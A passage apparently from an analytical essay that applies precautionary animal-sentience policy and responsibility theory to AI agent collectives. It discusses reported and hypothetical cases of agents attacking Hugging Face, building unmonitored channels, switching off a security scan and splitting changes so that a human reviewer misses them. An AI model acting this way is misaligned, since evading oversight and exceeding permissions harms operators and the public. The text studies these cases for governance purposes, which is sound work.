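An operator who can't tell whether a collective is one agent still has to decide what to let it do. Animal welfare policymakers face a similar problem when they decide whether cooks may boil crabs alive, because nobody can prove that crabs feel pain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has worked out in detail how much evidence should trigger precautions for such animals and how far the precautions should go.

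### How animal welfare policy handles doubt

*Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (Birch, 2017) defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as joy or pain. Birch adapts a principle from environmental law, arguing that when animals may suffer serious harm, a lack of full scientific certainty about their sentience is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent that harm.

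Two rules put this into practice. The first is that lawmakers should treat a whole order of animals, such as the 300 or so species of octopus, as sentient if sound experiments find at least one credible indicator of sentience in any of its species. The second is that animal protection law should then cover that order. Hermit crabs, for example, show a credible indicator when they weigh the quality of a shell against the strength of the electric shocks they receive inside it.

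The bar is low for the conclusion but not for the quality of the experiments, so anecdotes don't count. Birch accepts a single indicator because demanding more would delay protection for animals that few scientists study. But he rejects presuming that every animal is sentient until someone proves otherwise, because research could then rarely affect the law.

The British government later had to decide whether a planned law on animal sentience should cover any invertebrates, and commissioned a team at the London School of Economics (LSE) to review the evidence. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and used eight criteria:

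1. The animal has receptors that detect harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that integrate information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the receptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers or anaesthetics change its responses.
5. It trades off threats against rewards.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for instance by tending a wound.
7. It learns associations, beyond just getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
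8. It values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured.

The team rated its confidence that each group of animals met each criterion. High confidence that a group met three criteria counted as substantial evidence of sentience, five as strong and seven as very strong. Octopuses met seven and true crabs five. Low confidence meant that the evidence was thin, not that the animal probably failed. In a later update, Schnell et al. report that nautiluses met only one criterion, because scientists have hardly studied them, and that the team was never confident that any group of animals failed a criterion.

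Birch and colleagues nevertheless recommended that the law cover all cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and all decapods (crabs, lobsters, shrimps and their relatives). They could have left out the least-studied shrimps, but the law would then have had to name the decapod suborders. Few people know those names, and officials in every department had to understand the law. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, point out that laws often protect whole classes of animals for the sake of precedent, consistency and simplicity.

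The government accepted the recommendation and amended its bill, which became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act requires policymakers to pay "all due regard" to the welfare of the animals it covers, and a committee checks that they do. Because of the evidence, the government must now consider the welfare of crabs, but the evidence did not settle how anyone must treat them.

### Candidates and proportionate measures

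*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) extends the approach to fetuses, people with brain injuries, laboratory-grown brain tissue and AI. *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) describes the main change as asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking "Is it sentient?" A system is a candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help them design and assess precautions. A system that falls short of this is an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

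Candidate status obliges people to consider precautions proportionate to the risk. This is a change from the 2017 paper, which advised against weighing harm prevention against other policy goals once the evidence was sufficient. In the book, Birch considers the reasons for the risky activity and allows that the right response may be to do nothing. If dust mites turned out to be candidates, for example, there might be no reasonable way to help them.

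A proportionate measure has to pass four tests:

- It is permissible in principle, so it does not violate absolute human rights or depart too far from shared values.
- It is adequate, which means it reduces the risk to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible option can.
- It is reasonably necessary, imposing no costs beyond those needed for adequacy.
- It is consistent with how society treats comparable risks, and does not create a new risk as serious as the old one.

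Birch wants experts to decide which systems are candidates, and a panel of at least 150 randomly selected citizens to judge which measures are proportionate. If experts made both decisions, their values might determine the outcome without anyone noticing. When British scientific advisers recommended closing schools in March 2020, they implicitly judged that the harm to children mattered less than the danger of overwhelming intensive care units. They may have been right, but Birch thinks the public should have had a say in that trade-off.

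### Carrying the procedure over to AI collectives

Birch's framework is about sentience, not group agency. Much of what an equivalent for AI collectives would need already exists, but someone has to put it together:

| Step | What published work supplies | Extension proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a realistic possibility | Arguments that organised groups can be agents, and warnings that AI systems could form one by accident | Treating that possibility as a trigger for precautions |
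| List indicators | Separate tests of group goals, commitments and mutual dependence | Combining some of them in one list |
| Set a bar for candidates | Birch's bar for sentience | A bar for group agency |
| Choose measures | Most of the individual measures, and Birch's tests of proportionality | Stating what evidence would justify and lift each measure |

Group agency is a realistic possibility only if there is positive evidence for it, because almost nobody can conclusively rule it out. The probability doesn't have to be high. British officials use a scale that reserves "realistic possibility" for probabilities of at least 40%, but Birch considers that threshold too demanding.

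The indicators could be these:

1. Members act on a common record that others write to.
2. A procedure turns their reports into a view that the group keeps and corrects.
3. When a member disappears, others take over its work even though their own tasks don't require it.
4. Members keep pursuing an aim after an operator removes their individual reasons for it.
5. When an operator blocks one means to the aim, members look for another.
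6. Members with something to lose give it up for the group.
7. New members keep promises that the group made before they joined.

The first two come from List and Pettit's account of group agents. An investigator could look for the third, fourth and fifth in replays of an incident. The sixth resembles the hermit crab's trade-off, and the last comes from Pettit's stricter test.

A collective could become a candidate if there is high confidence in either of the first two indicators and at least medium confidence in one of the remaining indicators, provided the members' separate goals don't adequately explain the evidence. The first two aren't enough alone because many collectives have a shared record, just as a non-sentient animal could have receptors for harmful stimuli. This bar is looser than Birch's in one respect, because it accepts medium confidence while he requires experiments that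 meet normal scientific standards. It does so because evidence from an incident rarely comes from controlled experiments and the first precautions impose little burden.

| Collective | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The customer-support pipeline | The developer's list of steps explains what it does | Neither |
| The 45 agents that searched for security flaws | They shared a forum and specialised, but each could search without the others | Investigation priority |
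| The agents that attacked Hugging Face | They shared a message board, and some risked failing their own tasks for the "collective" | Candidate |

The third verdict is the most debatable, because many of the agents that took risks for the group thought they had little to lose. Someone who required high confidence in the sixth indicator would classify the group as an investigation priority instead. Neither status would be a finding that the group was an agent, and a court shouldn't treat either as one.

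### A ladder of precautions

These measures run roughly from the least to the most restrictive:

| Measure | Evidence that would justify it | Evidence that would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint logging, so that one timeline covers all the agents | The agents can affect one another | The operator has cut the links, and checks show that the agents have not replaced them |
| A named owner for the whole collective | Several teams or companies run the agents, or nobody can stop them all | The agents no longer work together |
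| Whole-system tests | The collective is a candidate, or its members could do something together that none can do alone | Enforced limits make tests of single agents reliable guides to the whole |
| Limits on shared channels | Messages draw agents away from their tasks, or agents build channels that nobody approved | In sandbox trials with the limits removed, agents keep to their tasks and approved channels |
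| Limits on credentials, budgets and starting new agents | The collective gathers more access than its members' tasks require | In repeated trials, agents give up access once they no longer need it |
| Suspension | The collective is causing serious harm, or works around weaker limits | The operator has found and fixed the cause, and the harm does not recur when testers recreate the original conditions |

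Most of these measures could be justified even if the group were certainly not one agent, as with the market of trading agents. The possibility that it is one agent matters most when an operator is choosing between measures aimed at individuals and measures aimed at the group. If the group could realistically have a goal of its own, removing the worst offender may achieve little, so it makes sense to limit the channel the others could use to keep pursuing that goal.

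A month without incidents isn't enough reason to lift a precaution, because the precaution may have prevented them. To find out, the operator has to relax it somewhere safe and see what happens. A precaution can also remain justified after one piece of evidence for it weakens. In 2005, European advisers recommended protecting decapods in laboratories, mainly because of experiments on how morphine affected crabs' defensive responses. A 2011 study cast doubt on that effect, but Birch notes that evidence of trade-offs had grown stronger by then, so the case for protection still held.

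The operator of the eight coding agents that keep switching off a security scan might consider logging their actions jointly, removing their permission to change the scan's settings, closing the channel they share, or suspending all eight. All four options are permissible in principle, although joint logging might not be if it recorded employees' private messages. Logging alone is inadequate because the scan would stay off. Removing the permission would keep it on, so closing the channel or suspending the agents is more than is reasonably necessary unless the agents find a way around the new limit. For consistency, the operator should ask whether a single agent with the same access could also switch off the scan. Closing the channel could also create a new risk, because the agents might improvise an unmonitored one, as OpenAI's agents did.

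Citizens' panels are better suited to general rules than to individual cases, since no company will assemble 150 citizens to discuss eight coding agents. A panel could advise, for example, on how much evidence should justify suspending a collective that a hospital relies on. Birch would let a panel add members to represent people whom a decision affects unusually severely. Here, these might be patients, or the staff of companies that agents could attack. Elected politicians would still make the law and could reject the panel's advice.

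The panels are also slow. Birch describes a meeting of about six days after a public consultation, whereas hundreds of the agents that attacked Hugging Face changed course within hours. Society therefore has to agree on the rules before an incident. This fits Birch's run-ahead principle, that regulation of potentially sentient AI should anticipate credible future developments as well as the risks of current technology. For AI collectives, this might mean requiring joint logging now, while most groups are small.

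### Where the analogy breaks down

Precautions for crabs protect the crabs, but precautions for AI collectives mostly protect people from the collectives. The framework for animals starts from a duty not to cause needless suffering, and an animal that can't suffer doesn't need that protection. An AI collective can do great harm even if it isn't an agent, so precautions can't depend only on whether it is one. Several rungs of the ladder therefore depend on what the agents can do together.

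Precautions to protect the public could also conflict with precautions to protect the agents. Birch considers large language models investigation priorities for sentience, though not yet candidates. If a later model became a sentience candidate, anyone suspending a thousand agents to protect the public might also have to consider the agents' interests. An operator facing an attack would still usually have good reason to stop them, but could no longer dismiss their interests just because they are software.

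A second difference is that animals don't know what scientists are looking for. Birch describes robotic patients at Imperial College London that are programmed to mimic pained faces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. A visitor might think that someone was torturing them. Language models raise a harder version of this "gaming problem", because their training data is full of descriptions of what people find convincing. A model can write movingly about its feelings without having any or intending to deceive anyone.

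The same problem affects group agency, since agents' talk of "the collective" may also echo their training data. Birch recommends looking for evidence of sentience in the computations a model has learned, rather than in its behaviour. Investigators studying a group can change members' incentives or remove a coordinator and observe what happens, instead of relying on what the agents say.

This doesn't fully solve the problem, because agents that recognise a replay may behave differently in it. Gaming can hide group agency as well as imitate it. A collective might conceal its coordination, or a developer might tell its agents never to write "we", to avoid the cost of whole-system tests. A low bar doesn't help if the indicators don't appear. Joint logging should therefore depend on whether the agents can affect one another, not on how united they seem.

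Generalising from one AI collective to another is also harder than generalising between animal species. The LSE team used the evolutionary relationships between species to extend findings from well-studied crabs to their relatives, but AI collectives have no comparable family tree. Even groups that run the same model can differ greatly. Riedl changed how a group coordinated by adding an instruction to think about the other agents. Candidate status should therefore apply to a particular combination of model, instructions, roles, channels and group size, and the operator should review it when any of these changes. A regulator may still prefer a broader, simpler category, such as all collectives whose members can start new agents, for the same reason that the British law covers every decapod.

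### Designing systems that are not borderline

Developers can often redesign an AI collective so that its agency is no longer in doubt, whereas nobody can redesign a crab to settle whether it is sentient. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has made a similar proposal for individual AI systems, that developers should build only those that clearly have moral status or clearly lack it.

A developer could make a group of coding agents clearly separate by giving each agent its own storage and a different part of the codebase, removing the message board, and having a fixed program combine their work. Or it could make them clearly one system by putting a single orchestrator in charge, with one plan, one record and the power to stop every sub-agent. The first design gives up the benefits of discussion. The second concentrates access in one powerful agent, which Hyland and colleagues want to avoid.

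A clear structure makes it easier to choose tests for a group of AI agents and to find out who could have prevented a harm. For a system with dangerous capabilities, a clear structure will often be worth some loss of performance. But making a system easier to classify doesn't necessarily make it safer. A tightly organised collective could clearly be a group agent and still have a harmful goal, and a group that only looks up recipes would need little attention from regulators even if its agency were uncertain.

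A design also has to stay as its developer intended, which did not happen in OpenAI's July test. Developers therefore have to enforce permissions to keep agents separate, and use logs to check whether the separation is holding. The ladder is more useful where agents from different companies meet in a market, because no single developer can redesign the whole system.

### Whether precaution has a stopping point

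Precautions might block useful systems, and a cautious regulator could always find another possibility to guard against. British bioscience organisations made similar complaints in 2009, when the European Union was considering protecting decapods such as crabs in laboratories. They argued that this would add bureaucracy without improving welfare, and would make research less competitive internationally. They also warned that if crabs became as burdensome to use as fish, scientists would have less reason to replace fish with crabs. The final law, passed in 2010, covered cephalopods but left out decapods.

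Birch replies that if scientists could always be trusted to treat animals well, animal research would need no regulation. If rules drove researchers abroad, that would be a reason to simplify the rules rather than abandon protection. Lawmakers can also preserve good incentives by applying lighter rules to some animals instead of excluding them from the law.

If only collectives had to undergo expensive tests, an AI developer might avoid them by merging five limited agents into one agent with all their permissions. Regulators could reduce this incentive by applying the same access limits to single agents as to collectives, and by requiring fewer tests of collectives whose members have narrow, enforced permissions.

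Birch also applies proportionality to a more drastic proposal. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because it might lead to suffering on a vast scale. Birch thinks this deserves public debate, but doubts that anyone can define the ban's scope well. A narrow ban would cover simple simulations of animal brains and miss large language models, while a broad one would stop nearly all AI research. He leans towards licences that require companies to follow a code of practice, be open about their work and submit to independent review. Because these requirements are lighter than a ban, applying them to too many systems would do less damage.

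This suggests applying the mildest measures on the ladder widely and the most severe ones rarely. Logging a thousand harmless collectives is a small burden compared with suspending them. The threshold rule described earlier also supports this, because less burdensome measures have a lower threshold.

Proportionality can't set a precise limit on precautions, because people disagree about how much protection is enough. Birch accepts this, so he wants a public process to make a decision and revisit it when significant new evidence appears. The run-ahead principle makes a limit even harder to set, since someone can always describe a more dangerous future collective. One way to contain this problem would be to let forecasts justify only light measures, such as logging, and to require evidence about the particular collective before anyone suspends it.

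## Assigning blame without letting people shift it to the AI

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person or organisation seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would create such gaps, because nobody can predict well enough what they will do. AI collectives seem to make this worse, since a developer may know its own agent well and still not foresee what it will do among other agents.

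In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham explain the usual conditions for moral responsibility using legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The captain had a role that included keeping the ship safe, caused the wreck, and had the capacity to be responsible, which requires a sound enough mind and access to the relevant information. Someone who meets all three conditions is morally responsible, and others may demand an account of their reasons.

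A responsibility gap arises when the people who had the role and caused the harm couldn't have known what would happen. But Rubel and colleagues count what someone could reasonably have found out as well as what they knew, which eliminates many apparent gaps. For example, a developer that never tested its agents together can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know what such a test would have shown.

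### The answer from corporate liability

List looks to corporate liability for the gaps that remain. A company can be liable even when none of its staff is, and some jurisdictions have extended this from civil to criminal liability. List told Franklin and Rachman that we face a similar choice about AI. We can treat the harm like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame, or find a way to assign responsibility for it. If a suitably organised group can be responsible when none of its members is, an AI collective might be too.

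List doesn't claim that everything about corporations carries over to AI, and asks how anyone would punish an AI system. Holding a company liable also usually gives the victim another defendant, because employees who did wrong can still be liable. Blaming an AI collective usually adds nobody who can pay, and may draw attention away from the company behind it.

The corporate model therefore works better when applied to the company that runs the agents than to the group of agents itself. American law already has a suitable rule, vicarious liability, under which an employer takes on an employee's entire share of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total put the employer over the 60% threshold at which it could also have to pay other defendants'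 shares. If courts treated AI agents like employees, a company could not escape liability by pointing to its agents' autonomy.

### How agency laundering works

Rubel and colleagues call the opposite move agency laundering. In their first example, a university department chair has the power to abolish a subject and wants to do so without angering its teachers. The chair hands the decision to a committee whose members all want to abolish it too, and later tells the teachers that the committee decided.

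They define laundering by five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A person or organisation is morally responsible for some area.
2. It ensures that something else, such as a process, a person or another body, is part of the cause of what happens there.
3. It presents that other thing as having morally relevant qualities, such as being neutral or reliable.
4. By doing this, it obscures how far it caused the result itself.
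5. It therefore fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

Air Canada tried something like this in a case that a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. The chatbot on the airline's website had told a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, rejected the argument, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

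The first three conditions clearly held. The airline was responsible for what its website told customers, it had a chatbot provide some of that information, and it offered the chatbot as a source that customers could rely on. If the airline's argument had succeeded, the other two conditions would also have held, because nobody would have had to explain why the chatbot contradicted the airline's policy. The tribunal prevented this by continuing to treat the website as the airline's own.

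The definition doesn't require the other thing to lack agency. The chair would still be laundering even if the committee were a real group agent, with its own procedure and view. So a developer would not clear itself by proving that its collective was a group agent. It would still have to explain why it built the group, what it expected the group to do, and why it gave the group that much access.

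The fifth condition keeps the definition from covering all delegation. Suppose the chair knows that any committee would abolish the subject, but appoints one out of a sincere belief that the department should be governed democratically. The chair then has to account only for forming the committee, and can do so. Similarly, Rubel and colleagues don't think Uber launders its agency when its app reminds drivers how close they are to their earnings goals, because the company openly says it does this to keep them driving. They do object when the app tells drivers that prices will probably surge and urges them to work. Uber's co-founder said that the market set those prices, although Uber had designed the system that defined surge periods and used them to get more drivers working.

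An organisation can launder its agency without intending the harm. In 2017 reporters found that they could aim a Facebook advertisement at people in an anti-Semitic category that algorithms had created from users' profiles. The system also suggested more categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook replied that it had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues think this was probably true, but that Facebook still owed an explanation of why it had built an advertising system that ran with so little supervision.

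### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people blame an AI system, and whom they blame when they can't assign fault to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors, and each judged two of four imagined accidents. These included an AI system deleting a business's data and one leaking an author's unpublished manuscript. The jurors first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

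Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. Jurors blamed the AI more often in the two cases designed so that the company deploying it contributed to the harm (37% and 40% of judgments) than in the two where the company didn't (10% and 16%). One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and put no separate blame on the company, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

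Three jurors who started with the same division show what could happen to the AI's share:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share of the fault to the company that deployed it. The second raised everyone else's share in proportion, which slightly increased the shares of the victim and the user. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's.

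How often blame "leaked" to the victim or the user depends on whether the second juror's answer counts as a leak. It counts if the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, and blame then leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). If proportional scaling is acceptable, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The researchers left two judgments out of this second count because they had put all the fault on the AI, so no one else had a share to scale up.

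The higher figure is the relevant one for anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee. The lower figure is better evidence that people move blame away from the company, since scaling up may be the easiest way to make the numbers add up to 100. Both figures come from people who read short descriptions on their own, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with. Each case also involved a single AI system, and jurors may find it easier or harder to blame a group of AI agents.

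Jurors who saw more capacity for planning or feeling in the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more likely to give the AI a larger share of the fault. This offers little support for the explanation that people blame AI because they think it has a mind.

### When people keep developers in view

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five experiments on how people judge the causes of a harm. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

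The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants thought the developer was a major cause in both versions, and judged it about as harshly for skipping the tests as for ignoring the results. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. So people who see an AI as an important cause of a harm can still hold its developer responsible.

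This seems more reassuring than the mock-juror study, but the two are compatible. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the AI without blaming the developer less. The mock jurors had to divide 100 points among the parties, as real jurors often do, so giving more to one meant giving less to the others. The story about the hacked accounts also said what the developer had done wrong. An incident report that describes only the agents' behaviour leaves readers to work that out for themselves.

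The fifth experiment, the most relevant to collectives, divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out, and didn't mention a developer. When the user had asked only for money, the user's average rating as a cause was 25, down from 51 with the undivided AI, and their blame was 28, down from 50. The tool was rated 78 as a cause, close to the undivided AI's 80, and the model was rated 69. The two versions came from separate rounds of recruitment, so some of the difference could be due to the participants. But if the effect is real, treating a collective as separate agents wouldn't protect against laundering, because a company could lower the blame on whoever gave the instructions just by describing its system as many agents instead of one.

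### When the nearest employee takes the blame

Refusing to attribute agency to AI, and always blaming a person in order to prevent laundering, can lead to blaming the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator closest to an automated system, who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

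In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, who was there to take over if necessary, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been watching a video on a phone and was partly to blame. But Uber had designed the driver's job around watching a machine that rarely needed help, which people do badly.

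Carro and Lagnado's third experiment suggests that people readily blame the human. It swapped the roles, so the AI told a person to hack the bank accounts and the person did it. Participants rated that person's blame at about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that carried out the same instruction from a human. Hacking a bank is obviously a crime, though, so people may be more forgiving of an employee who approves a plausible suggestion.

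Suppose the eight coding agents that keep switching off a security scan need an engineer's approval for each change. The engineer approves 200 changes a day, and the agents have learned to split the change to the scan into harmless-looking pieces. An investigator who describes what the agents did as a group will see that a person checking one change at a time could hardly have noticed the scan being switched off, and will ask who designed the review that way. An investigator who refuses to describe the agents as pursuing anything together will instead find several careless approvals by one engineer.

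Because List separates intentional agents from moral ones, the second investigator doesn't have to blame the AI agents. Describing their agency accurately can even help show which people had real control.

### A claimed proof that blame cannot be fully assigned

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that some responsibility gaps are unavoidable. Their theorem concerns groups in which humans and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a diagnostic model might inform a treatment model, whose advice a doctor reviews, and the doctor's response then feeds back into the diagnostic model. They lay down four axioms for dividing responsibility:

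- **Attributability:** only those whose actions made a difference to the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

They then measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest product among the AI agents in such loops, and n the number of participants in the smallest loop. The proof has three steps. Some outcomes depend only on the participants in the loop, so by the first axiom only they can bear responsibility. Each participant has to predict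 the behaviour of at least one autonomous agent, which limits their foresight, and so their share, to 1 − Λ. Together they can therefore bear at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than the required 100% whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/n

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. In the paper's example of a trading firm, Λ is 0.62, so each participant can bear up to 38% of the responsibility, and the total of 114% is just enough to cover all of it. If Λ rises to 0.70, each can bear at most 30%, which leaves 10% unassigned. Without a loop there is no such limit, however autonomous the agents are.

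The argument depends heavily on the foreseeability axiom, which is hard to accept. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing there is a 5% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone. The axiom limits the driver's responsibility to 5%. If nobody else contributed, the other 95% belongs to no one, even though no AI was involved. Courts instead ask whether a careful person would have foreseen that sort of harm as a risk, and a driver who ignored a 5% risk can bear all of the fault. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid the problem for groups below their threshold by assuming that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 100%, but the driver's is only 5%.

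The first step also leaves out whoever built the loop. The model includes only the humans and AI agents who act in the loop, so it assigns no share of responsibility to the company that connected them and decided how much they could do without approval, even though that company is the obvious candidate in most real cases. The AI agents can bear shares. If the trading firm's loop has one human and two AI agents, the human can bear at most 38% of the responsibility, and the agents must bear at least 62%. This division would satisfy the axioms, but it would leave most of the responsibility with software that can't pay or explain itself.

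Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They also say that their simulations of 3,000 groups test only whether the mathematics is consistent, not whether it describes real systems. So the theorem shows that one strict way of dividing responsibility among the participants can fail, not that nobody is responsible. It may be more useful as design advice, since a company that wants individuals to answer for decisions can stop its agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses while the decision is still open.

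### A check for laundering

Four questions can help an investigator or a judge to notice when an account of an incident moves blame onto the AI:

1. **Who chose the architecture?** This includes the number of agents, their tasks and permissions, and the channels between them.
2. **Who could have foreseen the harm?** The answer should include anyone who could have found out through a reasonable test.
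3. **Who could have stopped it?** A person counts only if they had the authority, the information and enough time.
4. **Who gains from the wording?** One way to find out is to rewrite each sentence about the AI with a person or company as its subject.

In the example of the security scan, "the agents evaded review" becomes "the company had one engineer review 200 changes a day, one at a time". If the new sentence is true and explains more, the old one obscured part of the explanation. The first three questions follow the conditions of role, capacity and cause. They protect the engineer as well as the public, since the engineer didn't choose the system and had little chance to stop it. If the answers identify different people, the blame should probably be divided. The answers don't prove that anyone did wrong, because a company can choose an architecture carefully and still be unlucky.

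### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state alleges that they broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

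Both claims are about the company's conduct, so the state doesn't have to prove whether the 700 or so attacking agents were one agent or many. The number of agents might still affect the penalty, since the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated the whole attack as one violation, the two defendants would owe $5,000 between them. If it counted one violation per agent, they would owe about $3.5 million. But a court could instead count misleading statements or something else. The state is also asking for court orders, restitution and any profits from the violations.

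On the first question in the check, OpenAI chose the tasks, the number of agents and the barriers meant to keep them apart. On foresight, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards in training since May, which supports the state's claim if someone at OpenAI knew or should have known about it. The state also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, while publicly disclosing only 27 incidents. That helps to show foresight only if enough of the more than 80 incidents happened before July.

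OpenAI could have stopped the attack by ending the agents' runs, and the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. The dispute will probably be about whether anyone was watching closely enough to know that the runs should be ended. Bonta alleges that nobody was monitoring the experiments adequately.

The phrase "Autonomous agents attacked the platform" could help OpenAI by suggesting that nobody directed the agents, but the state uses similar language to show how dangerous the experiment was. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a joint demand by 15 states, describes a single experimental model that gained access to several networks. Officials in both states direct their demands at the company, whether they describe one model or hundreds of agents.

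The public evidence doesn't clearly show that OpenAI has laundered its agency, which would mean using its agents' independence to avoid explaining its own choices. In August it acknowledged that its models had got past its controls and into Hugging Face's systems, and described how it would strengthen its safeguards. If it did hide more than 50 other incidents, that would be a serious failure to account for what happened, but hiding them wouldn't by itself be agency laundering.

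### Colorado's rule on dividing fault

OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test, so the state didn't have to decide which of two companies to pursue. Often one company develops a model and another deploys it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability for agents' actions, especially in the liability of model developers.

A Colorado law passed in May 2026 and taking effect on January 1, 2027 deals with one such situation. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the rule applies to discrimination claims about consequential decisions that certain automated systems materially influenced. It divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. It assigns no share to the AI, so neither company can reduce its own share by blaming the system. But the rule is narrow and wouldn't have applied to a break-in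 like the one at Hugging Face.

The hard part of assigning blame for an AI collective is likely to be deciding how much each company was at fault. Suppose an employer buys one agent to screen applications and another, from a different developer, to score interviews. Each slightly favours younger people, and together they reject nearly everyone over 50. The employer chose to combine them and could have noticed the problem by comparing rejection rates, so it is probably mostly at fault, unless a developer had said that its agent was safe to combine with others. The employer will still want to blame the developers' models, while the developers will want to blame how the employer configured them.

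Dividing fault doesn't settle who pays if one party can't. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and puts 60% of the fault on the employer, which has gone bankrupt, and 20% on each of two developers. If each party owes only its own share, the applicant gets $40,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the full amount from either developer. Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI, though they accept that it could be hard on small companies.

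Jurors might invent fault in a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The mock-juror study tested this by explaining rules of this kind and showing what each division of fault would mean in money. After this explanation, jurors moved a party across a legal threshold in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 when they hadn't heard of the threshold. Those who did so and gave a reason tended to make a new argument about the facts without mentioning the money, so a judge might not notice.

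Joint and several liability also can't help when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to the victim alone, because that reduces the damages owed. Jurors did this in 23 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. A judge could prevent it by telling jurors to count the AI's conduct as the deployer's own, much as the Pennsylvania court added the employee's share to the employer's.

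## Assigning the duty to repair the harm

A person can have a duty to put a bad situation right without being to blame for it. Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, gives the example of three siblings whose parents go out to lunch. The youngest, who is six, scatters toys across the living room. Even if the parents know who made the mess, they can tell the eldest to clear it up because they left her in charge. If the youngest were too ill to tidy, giving him the job would be pointless.

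Philosophers call the duty to repair a harm remedial responsibility. It matters for AI collectives because victims need help even when there is a responsibility gap or investigators never agree whether the collective was one agent.

Fault can still be relevant. *Reparative Justice* (2018) argues that people can owe repair without being fully culpable. Their conduct only has to be faulty enough that it is morally better for them to bear the cost than to leave it to the victims or to people who did nothing wrong. By this standard, a company that tested its agents a little carelessly could owe repair even if nobody thought it deserved punishment.

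### Miller's six grounds

The political philosopher David Miller developed an account of remedial responsibility to decide which nations should relieve suffering in other countries. Dzah lists six connections that can give a nation this duty, and they can also apply to people and companies:

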